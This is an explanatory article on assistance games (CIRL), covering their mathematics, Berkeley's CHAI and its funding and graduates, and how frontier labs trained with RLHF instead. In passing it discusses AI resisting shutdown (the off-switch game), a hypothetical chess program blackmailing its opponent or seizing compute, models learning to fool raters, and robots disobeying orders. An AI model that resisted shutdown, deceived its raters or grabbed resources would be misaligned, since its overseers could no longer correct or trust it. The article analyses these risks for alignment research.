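# Assistance games: an alignment idea that spread in universities but not in frontier-lab training

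## What an assistance game is

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI system that helps a person. The two act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what produces it. The AI system starts with a set of possible goals and tries to help while learning from the person's words and actions which goal is right. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model under the name in its title, which researchers shorten to CIRL. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, advised by his co-authors Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell.

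The assistance game was proposed to address a concern about how engineers build AI systems. Usually a designer writes down an objective, often as a reward function (a rule that scores what happens), and an algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest score. If the rule is wrong, the behaviour will be wrong too, and a stronger algorithm makes matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take an example from the textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig, in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best plan is to dump and clean up the same dirt repeatedly. Their remedy is "not to put a specific purpose into the machine at all". The machine gets one fixed instruction, to maximise the person's reward, and has to find out what that reward is.

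The assistance game became the signature idea of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell leads at Berkeley. The companies behind the best-known AI assistants mostly used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead. RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that a second model, trained to predict human ratings, scores highly.

### Two faults in inverse reinforcement learning

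Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed CIRL to fix two problems they found with using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to align robots with people. IRL means inferring what someone wants from how they behave. Ordinary planning starts from a reward function and works out the best behaviour, while IRL starts from the behaviour and works back to a reward function that would explain it. This seems to solve the whole alignment problem, since a robot could watch people, work out what they value, and act on the result.

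One problem is that the robot ends up with the person's reward as its own. If a robot learns from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, and then maximises the reward function it has learned, it will want coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell gave a fuller example in a podcast interview (Filan 2021). The robot watches someone get up, wash and fetch a coffee, and the next day it washes its own face and tries to drink one. A useful robot would make the coffee while the person was washing. The fix is to define the robot's objective as reward *for the person*, which Hadfield-Menell regards as a minor tweak.

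The other fault is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if unobserved, while the robot only watches. But the quickest way to make coffee is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A person who knew the robot was learning would explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are, and the robot might ask what a button does or try to make a cup itself and get it wrong. IRL allows for none of this. Language is the worst case. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that nobody can describe a goal in words to a system using IRL, because it would treat the words only as an example of how to talk.

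An assistance game has to include the person as a player. The principal–agent problem in economics is similar, with an employer setting incentives for an employee who has his own aims. The machine in a CIRL game has no such aims, so everything that goes wrong comes from what it has not yet learned. This is a large assumption, because the model starts with a machine that already has the right kind of objective and leaves open how anyone would train one.

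### The parts of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by a short list of parts. The right-hand column shows each part in a cooking game from Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In that game, a person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes), and a robot helps without knowing which.

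| Part | Symbol | In the cooking game |
|---|---|---|
| States of the world | $S$ | How many units of each ingredient are ready |
| The person's actions | $A^H$ | Prepare one unit of bread, meat or tomato, or do nothing |
| The assistant's actions | $A^R$ | The same four options |
| Transitions | $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ | The counts rise by what the two have just prepared |
| Reward parameters | $\theta \in \Theta$ | The recipe, which only the person sees |
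| Shared reward | $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | 1 when the right dish is ready, otherwise 0 |
| Prior | $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ | An empty counter, and a probability for each recipe |
| Discount factor | $\gamma$, from 0 to 1 | How much less a later meal counts |

Play begins with a draw of the starting state and θ from the prior. The person sees θ and the assistant does not. At each step both see the current state and act, both receive the same reward, and each sees what the other did. (In the 2016 version they choose at the same moment. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, let the person move first, so that the assistant can respond within the same step.)

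A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The person's policy $\pi^H$ may use θ, whereas the assistant's policy $\pi^R$ can use only the history that it has observed. The quantity that both players want to make large is the joint expected return:

$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The average runs over the draw of $(s_0, \theta)$ from the prior and over any later randomness. Both players share the same $J$, so neither can gain at the other's expense. The formula has no separate terms for teaching, learning or asking, so when the players do these things, it is because doing so raises $J$.

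θ can be anything that pins down what the person wants. For a coding assistant, it might be the set of tests that the finished program should pass. It stays constant for the whole game, though, and both players know the prior, and the 2016 definition also lets both of them see the entire state of the world. Later work loosens some of this. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) covers players who each see only part of the state. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a repeated version in which the person observes a hidden fact about the world and the assistant observes nothing except the person's actions.

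### Ask or act

A small game shows where the behaviour comes from. A user wants either A or B, and the assistant's prior puts probability 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B. The user and the assistant receive the same payoff, which is 1 if the assistant does the right thing and −1 if it does the wrong thing. Asking the user subtracts 0.1 from that payoff because it takes up the user's time.

Suppose the assistant acts at once. Its best guess is A, which is worth

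$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-1) = 0.2.$$

If it asks first, it loses 0.1 but learns the answer and then does the right thing for certain. Asking is therefore worth $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, so it asks. If asking lowers the payoff by $c$, it is worth $1 - c$, which is more than 0.2 as long as $c$ is below 0.8.

The same calculation shows when the assistant should stop asking. If its probability for the more likely option is $p$, acting is worth $2p - 1$, so asking is better only when $c < 2(1-p)$. With $c = 0.1$, the assistant should ask when $p$ is below 0.95 and act when it is above. Higher stakes also favor asking. If a wrong act is worth −10 and $p = 0.6$, acting at once is worth −3.4, while asking is still worth 0.9.

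All this assumes that the assistant understands the reply. If it misunderstands the reply with probability $\varepsilon$, asking is worth $1 - 2\varepsilon - c$. At an error rate of 0.4 the reply is useless, because following it makes the assistant right 60% of the time, the same as guessing A. The value of a question depends on the *human model*, the assumption about how a person's words and actions relate to what the person wants.

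RLHF trains a system to maximise a prediction of how a human rater will score its output. In an assistance game, a rating is one of the person's actions, so it is evidence about θ, and changing the rating does not change the reward. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), who trained an assistant for a building game by this method in *AssistanceZero*, argue that a system rewarded through ratings gains by fooling the raters, and that one rewarded for each reply separately has little reason to ask questions. In the game of A and B, for example, if raters score each reply alone, the guess averages 0.2 and the question scores −0.1, so training favours the guess. Scoring whole conversations would largely fix this. Deception is harder to fix, and an assistance game's protection against it is only as good as its model of the human. An assistant that assumes people never err would take a thumbs-up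 from a fooled user as proof that it had done well.

### From two players to one

Finding the best pair of policies looks much harder than planning for a single agent. The players have different information, so in general each may need a belief about what the other believes. The general problem is called a decentralised POMDP. It is NEXP-complete, which puts it in a class of problems so hard that the time general algorithms need grows doubly exponentially. A plain POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the one-player version. The player makes a series of decisions without seeing everything that matters, and acts on a belief, meaning a probability for each thing that might be the case. The assistant in the game of A and B was solving a tiny POMDP.

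Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that every CIRL game reduces to a POMDP. Their argument borrows a device from control theory.

1. Imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see, namely the states and the past actions. Before every move the coordinator hands each player a rule that turns that player's private information into an action.
2. The assistant has no private information, so its rule is just an action. The person has exactly one private item, θ, so the person's rule is a short list: if you want the sandwich do this, if you want the soup do that.
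3. The coordinator then sees what the person does. Since the coordinator wrote the rule, Bayes' theorem turns the action into an updated belief, $b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b; \theta)$.
4. The coordinator is therefore a single decider, and the full state of the problem is the pair $(s, \theta)$. There are only $|S| \times |\Theta|$ such pairs. That is an ordinary POMDP.

The game needs no actual coordinator, because each player can work out what the coordinator would have ordered and do it. Every pair of policies in the game therefore has a matching policy in the POMDP with the same return, and vice versa. It follows that the assistant's belief about θ is a sufficient statistic, meaning that this belief and the current state together contain everything from the past that the players need to play optimally. In some optimal pair of policies, the assistant's actions depend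 only on the state and its own belief, while the person's actions depend on those two things and θ.

The drawback is that the coordinator has many more options. At every step it chooses an action for the assistant and a rule giving the person's action for each θ, so it has $|A^R| \times |A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ choices. In the cooking game that is $4 \times 4^2 = 64$. (Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives 32, which does not match its own formula.) With ten recipes there would be more than four million. The thesis avoids most of this growth by using the fact that the person knows θ, which lets an algorithm directly compute the person's best reply to any plan of the assistant's and drop the other rules. The problem is still a POMDP, though, and POMDPs are hard to solve.

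The theorem also doesn't carry over directly to real use, because the best pair of policies is what two players could achieve if they agreed on everything beforehand, and nobody can program the person. In the game of A and B, the user could say "one" for A and "two" for B, or the other way round. Either code works perfectly if the assistant uses the same one. If it uses the opposite one, it takes the penalty for asking and then does the wrong thing every time, scoring −1.1. The thesis also proves that two policies can each be the best reply to the other and still earn less than another pair would.

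Much practical work therefore fixes a human model in advance and solves only for the assistant's best response to it, which is a simpler POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues do this with a simulated person whose actions depend only on the state and θ. They cite the 2016 paper as showing that some optimal human policy has this form. This slightly overstates the result, because the 2016 corollary also lets the person's policy depend on the assistant's belief, and the person's only reason to teach is to change that belief.

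### Why it pays to teach

The 2016 paper uses a game about office supplies to make its case for teaching. A person values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ each, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two items in any mix. Then the robot, which has seen only that choice, makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

A person acting as if alone makes two staples whenever θ is below one half. If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1. But a robot running IRL infers from two staples that θ is somewhere below one half, averages over that range, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that the person values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person gains about 4 overall by giving up 0.02 at the start. The person's best policy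 is to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, and the robot's way of interpreting the choice is still a best response to that policy.

Teaching matters here only for people who are nearly indifferent, so averaged over all values of θ, it raises the return only from 69 to about 69.3. An experiment in the same paper shows a much larger effect. A simulated person steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot then starts from a random square and steers itself. A person who acts as if alone goes to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns about that square and little else. A person who teaches also passes through the other good area. The thesis reports the robot's average regret (the reward it loses by not knowing θ) over 500 randomly drawn reward functions. When the grid had three features to learn about, regret was 11.3 after ordinary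 demonstrations and 0.2 after teaching. With ten features, the figures were 16.1 and 4.3. The teacher was a program with an exact model of how the robot learned, so these results show how much teaching could help, but not whether people would teach that well.

In the cooking game, both soup and a sandwich need bread, so an IRL robot that sees the person pick bread learns nothing about which dish they want. But if the robot knows that a person who wants soup always starts with the tomatoes, it can infer from a first choice of bread that the person wants a sandwich. The literature calls the person's behavior *pedagogic* (choosing actions partly for what they reveal) and the robot's *pragmatic* (reading actions as choices made to inform). The pair finish the dish in two rounds, while a person who ignores how the robot will interpret their actions may need three.

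Sometimes a robot that reads people as if they were alone cannot be put right at all. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a block-building game with two target shapes. At a certain point a block on the side is the only good move for one shape, while for the other a block on the side and a block on top are equally good. The robot gives the first shape a prior probability $b$ and then sees a block go on the side. It reckons that move certain under the first shape and a coin-toss under the second, so Bayes' theorem gives

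$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b$ is less than one third, this stays under one half, and the robot goes on to build the second shape. Putting a block on top only strengthens its mistaken belief, so the person has no move that works. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a robot can overcome this limit if it expects its partner to choose informative moves, since a partner who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top.

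*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* cites experiments by Woodward and colleagues in which neural networks trained only on the shared reward of an assistance game learned to share information, seek it and answer questions. Designers therefore don't have to program these behaviors by hand.

### Precursors and the change of name

The idea of an assistant that works towards a hidden goal is older than 2016. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) modelled it as a hidden-goal Markov decision process in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. An agent picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and takes turns with an assistant that sees everything except the goal. The researchers tested the approach on people playing two game-like tasks and navigating folders on a desktop computer, where the assistant guessed the destination and offered short cuts.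 The approach substantially reduced the users' work. The researchers also proved that optimal assistance is PSPACE-complete (very probably out of reach of any efficient algorithm) even when nothing in the environment happens by chance.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this model as a special case of theirs in which θ specifies a goal state. But Fern and colleagues treat the user's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. The user may act well or badly but does not adjust to the assistant's beliefs, so the model cannot represent a user teaching the assistant.

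In shared autonomy, a line of robotics research, a person steers a machine such as a robot arm while the machine predicts the target and helps with the movement. Laidlaw and colleagues list papers from this field by Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) and Javdani and colleagues (2015) among the early small-scale assistance games.

By 2021 Hadfield-Menell was using "assistance game" for the wider family and told Filan that CIRL was its simplest case, with one person, one robot and a goal that never changes. He also included the off-switch game, which models when a machine would let a person turn it off. Newer papers rarely keep the distinction. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac write that assistance games first appeared under the name CIRL, and Laidlaw and colleagues say much the same. "Assistance game" is the better description, since the definition of the game contains no inverse reinforcement learning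 (IRL). IRL appears only as a result, as the robot's best response to a person who acts as if the robot were not there.

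## How the idea spread through Berkeley and the universities

### A centre and its money

CHAI opened in August 2016, the year of the CIRL paper, with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy gave the sum and its reasons in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. It wanted to build AI safety into an academic field, and expected a centre at a major university to attract researchers who might otherwise never have encountered the subject and to secure its place within machine learning. It also thought no other mainstream academic of Russell's seniority was as focused on the risks of advanced AI.

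This case for the grant did not depend on CHAI working on assistance games. Open Philanthropy, the centre's main funder, expected it to study topics such as learning values from text and video, handling partly defined terms like "health" and "death", and working out how human values fit together when people are inconsistent. Its case included inverse reinforcement learning as one example but did not mention CIRL. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also funded Russell, did use the CIRL paper as its example of the centre's research when it reported the launch.

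Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but most of it was already committed. He did not plan to announce a centre without much more funding. He told Open Philanthropy that CHAI could spend $1.5 to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

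Later grants went to the university and to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that hires staff and buys equipment for university research groups.

| Date | Recipient | Purpose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | UC Berkeley | Launch of CHAI, five years | $5,555,550 |
| January 2019 | BERI | Research engineers to work with CHAI | $250,000 |
| November 2019 | UC Berkeley | CHAI's graduate students and postdocs, two years | $200,000 |
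| November 2019 | BERI | Machine learning researchers for one year, other support for two | $705,000 |
| January 2021 | UC Berkeley | Renewal, five years | $11,955,246 |
| February 2022 | BERI | A computing cluster for CHAI | $1,126,160 |
| After February 2022 | BERI | CHAI interns, two years | $1,050,000 |

Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, dates the two later university grants in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* and *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. Open Philanthropy updated the amount of the renewal in April 2024. It first put the internship grant at $500,000, but the total had reached $1,050,000 by May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*.

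The grants in the table total about $20.8 million, not counting a July 2017 grant to BERI. The 2016 grant was worth $1.1 million a year and the renewal $2.4 million, so Open Philanthropy's money alone left CHAI well short of the $7 million a year Russell had in mind. Dragan's group at Berkeley, the InterACT Lab, separately received $775,000 from Open Philanthropy.

The early work stayed close to the founding paper. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Hadfield-Menell and his three advisors posted *The Off-Switch Game* in November 2016, and May 2017 brought both CHAI's first annual workshop and a paper on when robots should obey. In April 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the centre, made public a weekly digest of alignment research that had begun as internal emails at CHAI. More than 200 people attended the seventh workshop, in June 2023.

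### Hadfield-Menell's thesis

Hadfield-Menell's thesis, completed in the summer of 2021, is the fullest account of the framework by one of its inventors. CIRL takes up one of its eight chapters, about 30 of 144 pages. Much of the rest is about why such a game would be useful.

In one of its models, a person gives a robot orders that are sometimes wrong. A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person, so a more useful robot must sometimes disobey. But if the robot's model of the person's preferences leaves out something the person cares about, there will always be some probability that it acts wrongly, however long it runs. This analysis grew out of *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), which Hadfield-Menell wrote with Smitha Milli, Dragan and Russell. Hadfield-Menell also gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed but incomplete version of someone's preferences will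 leave that person arbitrarily worse off.

A more practical chapter covers inverse reward design, in which the robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted in the setting it was written for. The robot uses Bayes' theorem to assign a probability to each possible true reward, and can then act carefully in settings the designer never considered. This method keeps the core of the assistance game, uncertainty about the goal, but leaves out most of the interaction between human and robot.

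The last technical chapter of Hadfield-Menell's thesis drops the assumption that the person knows what is best. The person faces a row of slot machines with unknown payoffs and learns about them by watching the robot pull the arms. Under some pairs of strategies, the person's choices serve only to encode what they have seen, and the best of these pairs learn as fast as any method could. If the robot decodes the choices differently from how the person encodes them, the result can be arbitrarily bad. The user and assistant with opposite codes in the game of A and B had the same problem. The framework's weakest assumption is that people follow the expected strategy, and Hadfield-Menell concludes that alignment methods have to cope with people who do not.

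His thesis acknowledges OpenAI among its funders, along with DARPA and the US National Science Foundation. Pieter Abbeel, one of his advisors, was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016–2017, according to CHAI's *Our People*. At least one leading laboratory therefore almost certainly knew about assistance games by then.

### The popular book and the textbook

Russell presented the idea to researchers from the start. His slides for a January 2017 workshop, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017), listed it under "value alignment", next to rival approaches such as keeping AI systems restricted or putting constraints on smart ones.

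Russell's book *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* presented the argument to general readers. It came out on 8 October 2019, according to CHAI's *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019). A few months later, Open Philanthropy paid a publicity firm $17,000 to promote it, according to Good Ventures' *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible*. Most of the book covers what AI is, how people might misuse it and why a very capable machine with the wrong goal would be dangerous. Russell's proposal begins only in the seventh of ten chapters. The eighth, on "provably beneficial" AI, explains assistance games through two small examples, the paperclip game and the off-switch game.

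Even readers who skip the examples will find the framework presented as three principles, which Russell repeats in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. These correspond closely to the shared reward, the prior over θ, and the use of the person's actions as evidence. But the principles include no human model, so they leave open how to infer preferences from behaviour, which is most of the technical difficulty.

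The book also goes well beyond the 2016 game, which has one person in it. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, summarized its agenda as reward uncertainty in "some extension of a cirl-like setup", with corrections for human irrationality, plus a form of utilitarianism that adds up the preferences of everyone on the planet. This utilitarianism would give less weight to people with less accurate beliefs, and perhaps also to motives such as envy. Turner noted that he was replying to a popular book, not a technical proposal. He later spent a year at CHAI as a research fellow. Rohin Shah gave the book a special issue of his newsletter and included summaries of the most relevant papers, so alignment researchers got the popular and technical versions together.

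Students are more likely to meet the idea in Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, whose fourth edition (2020) lists Dragan among its contributing writers. CHAI says the textbook, across its editions, has been used at more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries. The third edition (2009) surveyed other people's worries about superintelligent machines. In the opening chapter of the fourth, Russell and Norvig make their own case against giving a machine a fixed objective, which they call the "standard model" and conclude is "probably not the right model in the long run". Even in chess, they argue, a fixed objective is safe only as long as the machine cannot reason beyond the board, because a program whose only objective was winning might otherwise blackmail its opponent or seize extra computing power.

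They propose the assistance game as a remedy but don't name it until later in the chapter, where they list the chapters that develop it. Chapter 16 contains the off-switch result, chapter 18 formulates assistance games, chapter 22 covers inverse reinforcement learning, and chapter 27 discusses how human preferences are hard to infer and may be inconsistent.

The off-switch result is the one that Russell has used most to sell the idea. In the version on the slides of Russell (2019), a robot can act at once, which is worth some unknown amount $U$ to the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also wait and let the person decide. A person who knows $U$ will let the robot go ahead when $U$ is positive and switch it off when $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth

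$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do alone. The left-hand side is strictly larger whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. According to the textbook, uncertainty about what the person wants is both necessary and sufficient for the machine to gain by leaving its off switch usable. The proof assumes that the person judges $U$ correctly, which is a much bigger assumption than it sounds.

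Students may learn little about assistance games from Russell and Norvig's textbook. Russell and Norvig admit that "almost all of the technical material in this edition" still belongs to the standard model, because almost all AI research does. The section list given by the French bookseller Eyrolles has one section on unknown preferences, at the end of chapter 16. Chapter 18 covers decisions with several agents, but none of its four sections is named after assistance games, so the topic sits inside a section on something else. A lecturer could teach most of an AI course from the book, including search, probability, machine learning and reinforcement learning, without reaching assistance games. The textbook has probably done more to spread Russell's criticism of fixed objectives than to spread the mathematics he proposes instead.

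Russell made the same case in *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but by then public interest was moving elsewhere. The centre's annual review, *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023), records hundreds of talks and media appearances in the year to May 2023. The headlines it lists include ChatGPT, a human victory over a Go program, regulation, autonomous weapons and Russell's call for a pause in large AI experiments.

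### Where the doctoral students went

Ideas in computer science often spread when people leave a research group. CHAI lists fifteen former doctoral students. The table below groups them by the kind of institution where CHAI last listed them and marks those with known work on assistance games. The marks are based on CHAI's short biographies and Hadfield-Menell's list of collaborators, so a "no" means only that neither source includes such work.

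| Doctoral student | Research | Assistance games? | Posts, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Universities** | | | |
| Dorsa Sadigh (2012–17) | Safe and adaptive human–robot interaction | No | Stanford |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2013–20) | CIRL, the off-switch game | Yes | MIT |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac (2013–18) | Robot safety, CIRL with people who teach | Yes | Waymo, Princeton |
| **AI laboratories** | | | |
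| Rohin Shah (2014–20) | Assistants that start out not knowing what the user wants | Yes | Google DeepMind |
| Michael Dennis (2016–23) | Automatic design of training environments | No | Google DeepMind |
| Smitha Milli (2017–22) | Obedience, objectives for recommender systems | Yes | Meta |
| Sam Toyer (2018–24) | Agents that infer their owners' preferences | No | OpenAI |
| Olivia Watkins (2019–24) | Learning with a human in the loop | No | OpenAI |
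| **Non-profits** | | | |
| Vael Gates (2016–21) | Models of how people infer each other's intentions | Yes | Stanford (postdoc), FAR.AI |
| Adam Gleave (2017–23) | Reward specification, attacks on trained agents | No | FAR.AI (founder) |
| Dan Hendrycks (2018–22) | Robustness to unfamiliar inputs | No | Center for AI Safety (director) |
| Lawrence Chan (left by 2023) | Interpretability, assisting people who are still learning | Yes | Redwood Research, METR |
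| Daniel Filan (no dates given) | Understanding the workings of trained models | No | MATS |
| **Other companies** | | | |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert (2015–21) | Ethics of machine learning | No | Cornell Tech (postdoc), Hortus AI |
| Thanard Kurutach (2016–20) | Planning with learned models | No | Cruise |

The final column shows where people went after Berkeley, but some will have moved since, and CHAI does not keep the page up to date. Its biography of Hadfield-Menell still lists his July 2021 start at MIT as upcoming. Kurutach's entry is probably old too, because General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis in December 2024. The page also describes Chan and Filan as students who had not yet finished.

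Six of the fifteen worked on assistance games, if the count includes three people with limited involvement. Hadfield-Menell adapted parts of his thesis from a paper led by Milli and another led by Chan, but their research has mostly been about other things. Gates assisted on one project, working with Fernández Fisac, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths to solve CIRL without the usual assumption that the person and the robot are perfectly rational and can agree on a plan beforehand. The project instead used models of teaching and inference from cognitive science, and CHAI reports that the resulting robots were more competent collaborators.

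Two of the six worked in universities, two in laboratories and two in non-profits. Only the two professors had jobs that let them choose the topic and recruit students to work on it. Someone who joins a company's safety team or an evaluation group has to work on existing systems. Whether the CHAI graduates in the laboratories kept publishing on assistance games is a separate question from what they did there.

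Several of the other nine worked on neighbouring problems. For example, Gleave developed a way to measure how different two reward functions are, and Toyer was interested in agents that infer what their owners want. Learning rewards from people seems to have spread through the group more easily than the two-player game. This is unsurprising, because a student can study reward learning with ordinary machine learning tools, but to study the full game they also need a theory of how the person responds to the robot.

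### Who uses the framework

CHAI was broadening its research. In the 2023 review, Russell listed assistance games first among the centre's research areas, ahead of recommender systems, adversarial robustness, cooperation between agents and the social impact of AI. He described the area as the study of how AI systems can best learn from human instruction, "especially imperfect human instructions". This description is much looser than the 2016 definition and would cover most research on human feedback.

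The centre's student researchers published 32 papers that year, and none of the titles in the review contains the words "assistance game". A few papers dealt with related problems. Rachel Freedman and colleagues worked on learning a reward from several teachers, Micah Carroll and colleagues on human models that make AI systems better partners, and Joar Skalse, Russell and others on how much a given kind of data can reveal about a reward function. Newspapers covered a different result, in which CHAI researchers and their collaborators found a simple strategy that beats superhuman Go programs but that no human opponent would fall for. The June 2023 workshop covered eight subjects, from language-model alignment to human cognition, and assistance games were at most part of one of them, "human value learning".

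A yearly catalogue of technical AI safety research offers a view from outside. In its 2025 edition, Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists five outputs:

| Paper | Russell or Dragan a co-author? | What the title promises |
|---|---|---|
| *AssistanceZero* | Both | Solving assistance games at scale |
| *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* | Russell | Theory of assistance games |
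| *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* | Dragan | Assistance without a reward to infer |
| *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* | Dragan | Empowerment |
| *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* | Neither | Limits of alignment in general |

Four of the five papers have Russell or Dragan as a co-author. The exception, by Madhava Gaikwad, doesn't have "assistance" in its title. The catalogue also gives five "names" for the field: Skalse, Dragan, Caspar Oesterheld, David Krueger and Russell. All five appear in CHAI's 2023 review, Oesterheld as a graduate student and Krueger as an affiliate. The research seems to come from one network, though some of its members work at other universities.

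Only two of the five papers are strictly about assistance games. In two others, on empowerment, the assistant aims to increase a person's ability to affect what happens, so it does not have to work out what the person wants. These papers share the goal of the 2016 paper but drop the hidden θ. A paper can also cite CIRL for its statement of the problem, or as one item in a list of alignment proposals, without using it. A high citation count would therefore show that researchers know of CIRL, but not how many use it.

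The few papers that do use the game come from several parts of computer science. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to play one. *Observation Interference*, by Scott Emmons, Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and Russell, is game theory. In 2026, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues applied the theory of learning over repeated play. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, from the same year, is the clearest case of the idea spreading beyond Berkeley, because Fernández Fisac works at Princeton and neither Russell nor Dragan is an author. However, he learned the subject as a student at CHAI, where he worked on one of the first attempts to solve the game with realistic human behavior.

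Berkeley's newer graduates have mostly worked on other topics. The university's AI laboratory, which includes CHAI, introduced its 37 graduates of 2026 in a showcase (BAIR, 2026). Two of them had Russell as an advisor. Hanlin Zhu studied how language models reason and went to OpenAI, and Niklas Lauffer worked on language-model agents and multi-agent safety and went to Google DeepMind. None of the 37 mentions assistance games in their research summary, though the summaries are only a few lines long and could easily omit a paper or two. One graduate, Vinamra Benara, lists RLHF.

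## What the laboratories trained with instead

A laboratory adopts assistance games only if it uses them to train a model that it then deploys, not if it merely cites the idea or hires people who know it. The best evidence that laboratories have hardly done this comes from the framework's supporters. In 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, wrote that supervised training followed by RLHF had become the dominant way to train general assistants, and they called assistance games "a poorly studied method". They described training a language model with one as future work. If a laboratory had already announced such a model, they would have had good reason to mention it.

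*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) named RLHF as a key component in the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat. Hadfield-Menell and Dragan were among its 32 authors. It is harder to establish what the laboratories have done since, because they have changed their methods and might use most of an assistance game without calling it one.

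### Three tests

Searching for the name would miss such cases, so it is better to look for the parts:

- Hidden goal: the assistant's reward depends on a goal that it cannot see and that changes from one episode (one run of a task) to the next.
- Second player: the training includes a person, real or simulated, who pursues that goal in the same environment and reacts to what the assistant does.
- Uncertainty: the assistant treats several goals as possible and acts accordingly, for instance by asking when the answer is worth more than the interruption.

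None of these means much alone, since any exam with a secret answer key has a kind of hidden goal and a chess program has a second player.

Uncertainty is the hard one to check. An algorithm that solves the POMDP directly has an explicit belief about θ that an engineer could print out. A neural network that learned from reward alone may behave as if it had such a belief without containing anything labelled as one. Published descriptions of training can at best show whether the reward gives the system an incentive to act on its uncertainty, so outsiders can test only for that incentive.

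### Imitation and comparison

Laboratories start from a model that has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to imitate example conversations with good replies. This stage has no reward, so it cannot pass the hidden-goal test. The model may learn to ask questions if the example replies include some, but it will then ask in the kinds of places where the examples include questions, whether or not it already knows enough to act.

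RLHF comes next, and Casper and colleagues break it into three steps. The model produces pairs of replies, and raters pick the one they prefer from each pair. Engineers then fit a reward model, a second network $\hat r$ that gives each reply a score. The usual assumption is that a rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat r(A)}}{e^{\hat r(A)} + e^{\hat r(B)}},$$

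and the fitting makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If A scores 2 points more than B, the formula predicts that raters will pick A 88% of the time. The penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of its predicted probability, which comes to 0.13 if the rater picks A and 2.13 if the rater picks B. A surprising choice therefore moves the scores much more than an expected one.

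Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights $w$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_w}\left[\hat r(x) + \lambda(w, w_0, x)\right].$$

Here $x$ is what the model writes, $w_0$ is its weights before this step, and $\lambda$ is typically a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. (Papers on RLHF usually write θ for the weights, but here θ is what the person wants.) In practice, laboratories cycle through the three steps repeatedly.

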